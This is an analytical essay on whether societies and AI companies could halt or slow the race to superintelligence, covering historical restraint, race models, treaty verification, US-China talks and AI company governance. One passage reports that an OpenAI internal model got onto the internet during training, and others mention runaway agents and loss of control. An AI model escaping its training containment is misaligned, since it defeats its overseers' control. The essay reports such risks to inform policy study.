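The failed American limits on encryption are among the founders' best evidence. Strong encryption lets people send messages that even a government can't read, and it protects online banking and shopping. American export law classed it as a weapon. Scher and colleagues say this held back private companies' development and use of encryption until 1996. Software companies could generally export only programs with 40-bit keys, which were short enough that a graduate student broke one in three and a half hours in 1997.

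Secrecy failed to stop the spread of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. British intelligence worked out the main ideas by 1974 and told nobody, but American academics discovered them independently within three years and published them. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released free encryption software, which quickly reached other countries over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years but never charged him. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let the authorities keep a copy of each key. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and the government removed most export limits on encryption in 2000.

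### Research that scientists held back from

AI Impacts looks for cases in which people resisted a strong incentive because of ethical concerns or risks to others. Besides nuclear power, its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied solar geoengineering and human challenge trials. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown it to be safe, although showing that would require experiments. The taboo on the subject was strong but depended on a small community. After one prominent scientist broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

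In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had won approval. Ethics committees must approve medical experiments, and AI Impacts points out that people blame the committees for trials that go wrong but not for deaths a trial could have prevented. A company that defied the committees might have lost its standing in medicine altogether.

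AI Impacts thinks the main reason to doubt these examples is that it isn't clear who had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies. Society would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more. A country that paid for geoengineering would likewise share the benefits with everyone else.

Scientists are now trying to forgo a technology before anyone can build it. Life on Earth uses proteins and DNA that each twist in a particular direction. A mirror bacterium would use their mirror images, so immune systems might not recognize it and natural predators might not eat it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that somebody could build one within 10 to 30 years and that it might be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards creating one.

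Researchers had hoped to use mirror bacteria to produce large quantities of mirror-image drugs, The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports. But chemists can make mirror molecules without making a living organism, and making one would have no practical benefit, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Even so, the commitment not to create mirror life remains loose. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed one immediately. The United Nations' scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to build mirror life is growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

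### Does the founders' rule predict these cases?

The table compares the cases with the rule's conditions: a quick, overwhelming advantage to the adopter and no substitute.

| Technology | Advantage to the adopter | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Quick and overwhelming | A powerful ally, for some states | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Banned, with a huge Soviet breach |
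| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatment | No verified case |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Embryo testing, for most diseases | One known offender |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Other sources of electricity | Some countries refused it |
| Supersonic airliners | Probably negative | Ordinary jets | Abandoned in 2003 |
| Strong encryption | Quick and large | None | Limits failed |
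| Solar geoengineering | Large, but shared with everyone | Cutting emissions, more slowly | Not used on a large scale |
| Challenge trials | Large for the public, less for companies | Ordinary trials, more slowly | Rare |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Not yet possible |

Every technology the whole world has gone without fails at least one of the rule's conditions, so none of these cases refutes it. But only nuclear weapons and encryption come close to meeting all the conditions. Barnett and colleagues add two older examples of failed controls. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism, and Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad. In both cases, as with encryption, a government used the technology itself while trying to limit what others did with it. These cases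 are good evidence that useful technologies are hard to monopolize, but weak evidence about whether everyone could agree to do without one.

That leaves the bomb as the only case in which people tried and failed to jointly refuse something so powerful. One failure is little evidence about the odds of success. Even if half of such attempts succeeded, the first would have an even chance of failing.

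The bomb also shows that the rule is unclear about who has to refrain. If Barnett and colleagues mean that no capable state will give up a decisive weapon, the states that stopped or disarmed are evidence against them, unless an ally's protection counts as a substitute. If they mean that at least one state will build it, the rule holds, but it doesn't explain why encryption reached ordinary computer users around the world within about a decade while the bomb reached only ten states in eighty years. Encryption spread further and faster because anyone can copy a program for free, whereas making the material for a bomb takes large plants that inspectors can look for.

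To refute the rule, we would need a technology that several governments or companies could build, that experts had judged to meet all the conditions before anyone knew whether it would be built, and that everybody then went without for thirty years. The founders discount cloning because its benefits would take so long to arrive. By the same reasoning, thirty years is a long time to forgo a technology whose benefits would arrive in five years.

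Drago calls the founders' position unfalsifiable, because they can always decide afterwards that whatever people didn't build wasn't decisively important. He also observes that they first claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously, then narrow the claim to those with decisive advantages. He is right about how they use the rule, but the rule itself is falsifiable, since people can estimate the price of a substitute or the time to a payoff in advance. It hasn't yet had a fair test, because the founders chose its conditions knowing how the cases had turned out. Its fit with those cases is therefore weak evidence that it will hold for the next technology.

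### What the record implies for AI

AI meets more of the rule's conditions than anything the world has given up. Its owners can sell what it does, and nothing else could replace human workers across so many jobs. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The advantage may come slowly in medicine or banking, but it could come quickly in war or AI research. Restraint over cloning therefore gives little reason to expect companies and states to refuse machine intelligence permanently.

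Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, but nine states have them, and an agreement that limited superintelligence to nine states would not prevent the transition. AI Impacts notes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number of units built. Two nuclear plants, for example, might produce twice the waste of one. A single AI system might put the whole world at risk, and a success rate that was impressive for limiting nuclear weapons would then be inadequate.

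How far societies could restrain AI also depends on whether it is more like nuclear weapons or encryption. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared it to encryption, since both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses. That comparison now fits less well for training the most capable models, which takes enormous data centers full of specialized chips. But anyone with enough hardware can copy and run a model once its developer releases it or a thief steals it. Governments therefore have a better chance of stopping a model before it is trained than after it is released. Even then, AI Impacts points out that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognize.

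Other methods that worked in the past would probably be less effective against AI. Scientists kept geoengineering taboo while the field was small, but many thousands of people have built careers in AI. Limits on building nuclear plants slowed the technology because engineers learned by building them. An AI company barred from releasing its models could still test and improve them privately, though it would lose the sales that help pay for the next model.

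Societies have had more success delaying technologies than giving them up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century. Even the American limits on encryption, which eventually collapsed, kept strong protection out of much exported software for years. If one or two extra years of safety research would reduce the danger from AI as much as Amodei hopes, a limit on AI could be worth having even if it eventually failed.

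## Could rival companies and states agree to slow or stop?

Rival companies and states might each gain by ignoring a limit on AI while the others obeyed it. Whether they could still agree on one depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is.

### The same race at two levels of danger

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or stop. Let *q* be the chance that building it ends in disaster for everyone, whoever builds it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a disaster is worth −100 to each country. If there is no disaster, a country gets 10 for building alone, 2 if both build, and −5 if it stops while its rival builds. If both stop, each gets 3.

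| What happens | Payoff to a country | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It builds alone | 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* | 8.9 | −1 |
| Both build | 2(1 − *q*) − 100*q* | 0.98 | −8.2 |
| It stops and its rival builds | −5(1 − *q*) − 100*q* | −5.95 | −14.5 |

At 1%, a country does better by building, whether or not its rival does. It gets 8.9 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 0.98 instead of −5.95 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and get 0.98, although each would get 3 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that Vinge and the Mechanize founders describe.

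Once *q* rises above 7/110, or about 6.4%, building alone is worth less than the 3 a country gets when both stop, so a country that expects its rival to stop should stop too. A country that expects its rival to build should still build, because when *q* is 10%, building is worth −8.2 and stopping is worth −14.5. Both stopping and both building are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other to stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind.

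The trust a country needs in its rival before stopping falls quickly as the danger grows. If the chance of disaster is 7%, a country should stop only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will too. If the chance is 10%, it needs to be 61% sure, and if it is 20%, only 27%.

Making the disaster worse has a similar effect, but only on a country that trusts its rival to stop. If a disaster counted as −1,000, stopping together would be stable at any *q* above 0.7%. A country that expected its rival to build would still build, since it would suffer the disaster either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result with a more detailed model. It contrasts this with the nuclear standoff, where fear of destruction deters a first strike because a country that holds back avoids the war.

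That result depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. If the chance of disaster is 10% with one builder but rises above about 16% with two builders in a hurry, a country does better by staying out even if its rival goes ahead.

The game also assumes that both countries see the same danger. If one puts the chance of disaster at 10% and the other at 1%, the second will build regardless, and the first, knowing this, will build too. An agreement therefore depends on what the less worried government believes. Finally, the game has the countries choose only once, without seeing what the other is doing. In a race lasting years, a country could stop for a month, watch its rival and start again, which makes it less risky to stop first.

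In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries, one of which may be ahead in AI. They set the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 15% and vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both countries race if the catastrophe would be mild enough, especially when they are nearly level, and both pause if it would be bad enough. In between, the outcome may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake. Pausing becomes more attractive when winning brings a smaller advantage or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

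In this model, a country that pauses loses speed but can still win, so the result applies better to careful development than to a ban. The 15% is also a judgment, based on surveys in which researchers disagreed widely. Roussel and his co-authors, two of whom have posts at the Future of Life Institute, cite polls and open letters to argue that fear of losing control is rising. But in their model, the two governments themselves must have that fear.

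### How careful would the racers be?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that every team builds machine intelligence and models how much safety each would give up to win. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability matters more to winning than lowering safety does. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind a rival's success, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

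The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same safety, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

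*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the cases in which teams know more. With *μ* = 2 and the greatest enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
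| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners then, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. When *μ*, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 10, the chance of disaster in the model is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

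More surprisingly, information adds to the danger. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team without that information has no such reason. This counts against publishing every sign of progress during a race. It doesn't count against treaty inspections, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

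### Agreements between companies

Companies that want to slow down together also have to worry about competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing everyone down together, because those tools don't yet exist.

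In September, leaders of four companies publicly agreed that AI should advance more slowly. Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within days, and ChinaTechNews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reports that they compared the alleged agreement to price-fixing. The leaders' statements of support on social media were not a binding deal, but the lawsuit gives the companies a reason not to make one unless a law permits it.

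A company can legally slow down alone, but doing so can put it at a disadvantage. On 20 September, OpenAI found that an internal model had got onto the internet during training. It stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and later admitted that the pause had made it less competitive, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

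*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each company gains by getting ahead but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Three racing companies get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, while a common rule on how much research they do would stretch it to 69 months. These numbers come from an illustrative calibration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September, doesn't slow the race in the model, because it adds safety audits without reducing what each company gains from speed.

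### How many could break a deal?

An agreement to halt fails if even one capable member breaks it. If each member independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three members (1 − 0.95³) and 79% with thirty (1 − 0.95³⁰). To keep the total at 14% with thirty members, each member's chance would have to be about 0.5%. The risk also grows with time, so if three members each had a 5% chance of breaking the agreement every year, the chance that at least one would do so within a decade would be 79%.

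*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build general AI. Several of the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But hardly any of them could afford to train a leading model today, because that takes thousands of specialized chips.

Only a few companies can make those chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Governments with authority over these firms could find out where almost every new chip went. China is trying to build its own supply chain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably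 many years behind. If China succeeds, there will still be few enough chip factories to monitor, but monitoring the Chinese ones would require China's consent.

Better algorithms work in the other direction. If they keep getting about three times as efficient each year, a training run that takes thousands of chips today will take about a dozen in six years. A single invention can also suddenly reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. That is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

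Open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run, also increase the number of actors, because a new developer can start from a finished model. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, has the same effect. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

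Distillation makes it easier to catch up with a leader than to overtake one. If the leading companies all stopped, their imitators would catch up and soon have nothing better to copy. But more companies would then be close to the frontier, and any one of them might go on alone.

Copying could even make an agreement easier to reach, because it reduces the reward for building first. If rivals could copy a lone builder's system quickly enough to cut the builder's payoff in the game from 10 to 6, stopping together would become stable at a 2.8% chance of disaster instead of 6.4%. There are probably few enough actors for an agreement now, but their number will grow unless the agreement also slows research into algorithms.

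### How could anyone check?

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would regulate AI training runs by their total number of calculations. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need inspectors' approval and monitoring.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Running at half their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, but only about a week to perform 10²². Someone who secretly kept a hundred such groups and linked them efficiently could reach 10²⁴ in a week.

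Governments would look for the chips by following sales records, checking for unusual electricity use, encouraging whistleblowers and demanding inspections at short notice. New chips would be fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. Existing chips would be harder to find, but registering only new ones wouldn't be enough, because a hidden stock is dangerous however small its share of the world's total.

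Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell use from training. That is difficult with reinforcement learning, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant devices that would report a chip's activity remotely, but these are at an early stage. Until the devices work, inspectors would have to visit in person, and each country would fear that the inspectors were stealing its secrets.

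Improvements to algorithms are the hardest thing to check, because researchers can make them without a large data center. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. The treaty therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Scher and his co-authors think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them.

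That was more convincing in 2025, when they wrote it. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this point is close. A government could hide a few researchers directing thousands of AI agents more easily than it could hide a large laboratory.

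Imperfect inspections can deter cheating. Suppose a country that cheats in secret either becomes the sole builder or is caught in time, in which case the deal collapses and both countries build. At a 1% chance of disaster, cheating is worth less than complying if inspectors catch at least three quarters of secret projects. At a 5% chance, they need to catch only a fifth. Inspections therefore need to be better when countries fear disaster less.

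### A treaty or a threat

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty in which the United States and China would lead an executive council, and members would limit chip sales to countries that stayed out. The two powers could not stop AI by themselves, because a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The council would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project directly. Because countries could keep their chips, one that left the treaty might build superintelligence before the others could react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would add perhaps a decade to the time it needed, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

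In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect restraint to come from threats rather than agreement. A rival's superintelligence would endanger a country whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They therefore predict that great powers will disable each other's most threatening projects, for example by cyberattack, before those projects succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A country that stopped while its rival kept building would have less reason to build a superintelligence of its own, because it could sabotage the rival's project.

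Deterrence can begin without a signed agreement or much trust. But it needs much of the same knowledge as a treaty, because a country can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but expect it to slow AI rather than stop it permanently. They also point out that sabotage could lead to war. If AI projects became well protected against cyberattack, countries could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become very unstable.

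A treaty would at least state in advance which training runs are forbidden. Under deterrence, each government has to guess how much progress its rival will tolerate, and AI improves gradually, without a clear event like a nuclear test to mark when it becomes dangerous. Even a 2% chance each year that sabotage leads to war compounds to about 33% over twenty years. Deterrence might discourage an open rush to superintelligence for a few years, but it is poorly suited to maintaining a halt for decades. It could also lead to a treaty, if the fear of sabotage persuaded governments to negotiate.

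### The talks between the United States and China

Neither the US nor China has agreed to limit how powerful its AI becomes, but in May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said one aim was to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Restricting access in this way would benefit both governments whether or not they trust each other, and it would reduce the number of actors who could break a later deal.

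In Washington in September, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that it isn't clear what counts as an incident or who would answer.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the countries would negotiate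 them. Xi called for both countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The two countries remained rivals throughout. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told reporters beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

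Scher and his co-authors expect a halt to begin with small steps that build confidence. A hotline and an exchange of testing methods would be steps of this kind. But each side would give up almost nothing by taking them, so they would be weak evidence that either would accept a limit that required a real sacrifice. It would be stronger evidence if both sides let foreign inspectors into a large data center.

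Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency this month, hopes to agree a wider pact on AI at the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of reporting by Politico, says this too would need approval from both the United States and China.

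## How companies and investors steer AI now

No agreement between governments limits how powerful AI may become, so the companies that build it and the investors who fund it still make most of the decisions about it. But a company steers the transition only if its rivals would not have done the same thing a few months later.

### Who owns the models and the chips

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce the models or check companies' claims about the models' safety.

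A few companies also own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the largest share, about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, mostly on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The largest buyers had $156.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for all of 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

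The companies that train the best AI models often use chips owned by other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute doesn't go to the leading developers, though OpenAI and Anthropic's share is growing. If one developer stopped, the chip owners could look for another customer. Some owners even rent to competitors. Google and SpaceX supply computing power to Anthropic while building AI models of their own.

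### Three decisions, and what might have happened without them

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the design of the transformer. Most earlier language systems read a passage one word at a time. A transformer compares every word with every other word at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. This let researchers train much larger models. OpenAI used the design to build its first GPT model within a year.

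If Google had kept the transformer secret, somebody else would probably have found something similar. Researchers in Montreal had published its central mechanism, attention, in 2014, and a Facebook team published a fast parallel translation system a month before Google's paper. Google would also have struggled to keep the secret, since all eight authors later left, most to start companies. Even if nobody had found a substitute, other improvements in algorithms could have made up for the loss within about two years. Publication probably had more effect on who led the field than on how fast it advanced. With the transformer to itself, Google might have had no strong challenger for several years.

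OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was only slightly better than ones OpenAI already sold to developers, but anyone could use ChatGPT free through a chat window, and it had an estimated 100 million users by January 2023. Google and Anthropic could have released chatbots first. Google kept its capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public partly to protect its reputation. Anthropic had finished training its first Claude model in summer 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race.

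Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 is the closest thing to an experiment on whether one company's refusal matters. The race among AI companies began within months anyway, and without OpenAI, another company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or so. But waiting did not ruin Anthropic, which released Claude in March 2023 and now sells some of the most capable models.

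ChatGPT's larger effect was to make companies invest more in AI and move faster. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, and Google rushed to prepare its own chatbot. Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and paused work on advertising, shopping and health products so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*.

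Meta made the best-known early decision on open weights. In February 2023 it shared its Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked the weights publicly. That July Meta released Llama 2 for businesses as well as researchers. Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, also released open models. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American models in February 2025, and in March 2026 the top American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, Quartz reported. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open language model since 2019.

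Companies that are behind gain most from releasing open weights, because free models attract developers and push down the prices that leaders can charge. One company's refusal to release therefore changes little while several others have the same motive. Suppose five companies could each release a strong open model in a given year, and each has a 40% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 92%, and if one company refuses, it is still 87%. Together, though, the releases have had a permanent effect, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that in the first half of 2026 the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

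### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, but that it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million. Most of the $23.29 billion net loss used no cash. It came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, because Anthropic's value had risen.

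The same filing lists about $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all of them for computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports the largest ones: $161 billion to Broadcom for leased equipment, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon. About $70 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

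*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. Together these cover just over a quarter of what it has committed to spend under signed contracts. At its third-quarter rate, the company would need nine and a half years to earn the other $646 billion, even if it had no other expenses. Only a much larger company could pay for these contracts, so Anthropic has to keep growing or renegotiate them.

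By contrast, pausing training for a few weeks may cost Anthropic little or nothing in the short run. In the third quarter, customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had, and it bought $5 billion of extra short-term capacity at high prices. Chips that stopped training new models could have served those customers instead. Anthropic could lose customers later, though, if rivals release better models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this was already part of the reason growth slowed in the third quarter, although the shortage of computing could also explain some of the slowdown.

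Anthropic's suppliers have several kinds of influence over it. Broadcom leases it equipment, offers to lend it money for the lease payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google, which is both a supplier and a competitor, bought about $10 billion of shares. That purchase halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could ask Google for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the class of shares intended mainly for such business partners carries no general voting rights. The partners' power lies instead in the terms on which they will sell or lend Anthropic more.

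### Who can overrule management

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full formal authority, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no seat and no right to object. But within three days Microsoft had offered Altman and his colleagues jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him there. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

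A law firm hired by OpenAI to investigate Sam Altman's dismissal later attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Employees might side with a board that had found a model dangerous and said so. But a board that loses both the staff and the main investor no longer has a working company to govern, even if it keeps its legal powers.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The change removed the cap on investors' returns, which had been 100 times their money for the first investors. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove directors, so it has much the same legal power as the board of 2023. It owns about 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft does. But most of the Foundation's wealth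 now depends on OpenAI's value, so a decision to slow down would also shrink its charitable budget.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it divides control among three groups. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders share 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, through a company in which each of them has one vote. Public shareholders have most of the rest. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could replace directors until a majority was willing to dismiss him.

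Employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In a crisis like OpenAI's, staff would then have a formal say and could also threaten to resign. Once most of the founders have left, their special votes end and the board splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outsider would then need several years to replace most of the board.

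This structure does more to protect management from investors than to protect the public from management. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder holds more than 240 million shares, counting some options. At the closing price on 20 November, each founder's stake was worth over $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to keep the share price high but does not remove it, since a lower price would also leave them less to give. The prospectus warns investors that the company may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission, so shareholders would have little reason to be surprised if it did.

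### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control." Altman soon made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

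Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

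| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
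| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined passages | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| How the evaluator can respond | Dispute a removal in public | Explain how a removal affects the conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish information it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule matters because employees are often the first to know what official records leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that employees "help you find your blind spots."

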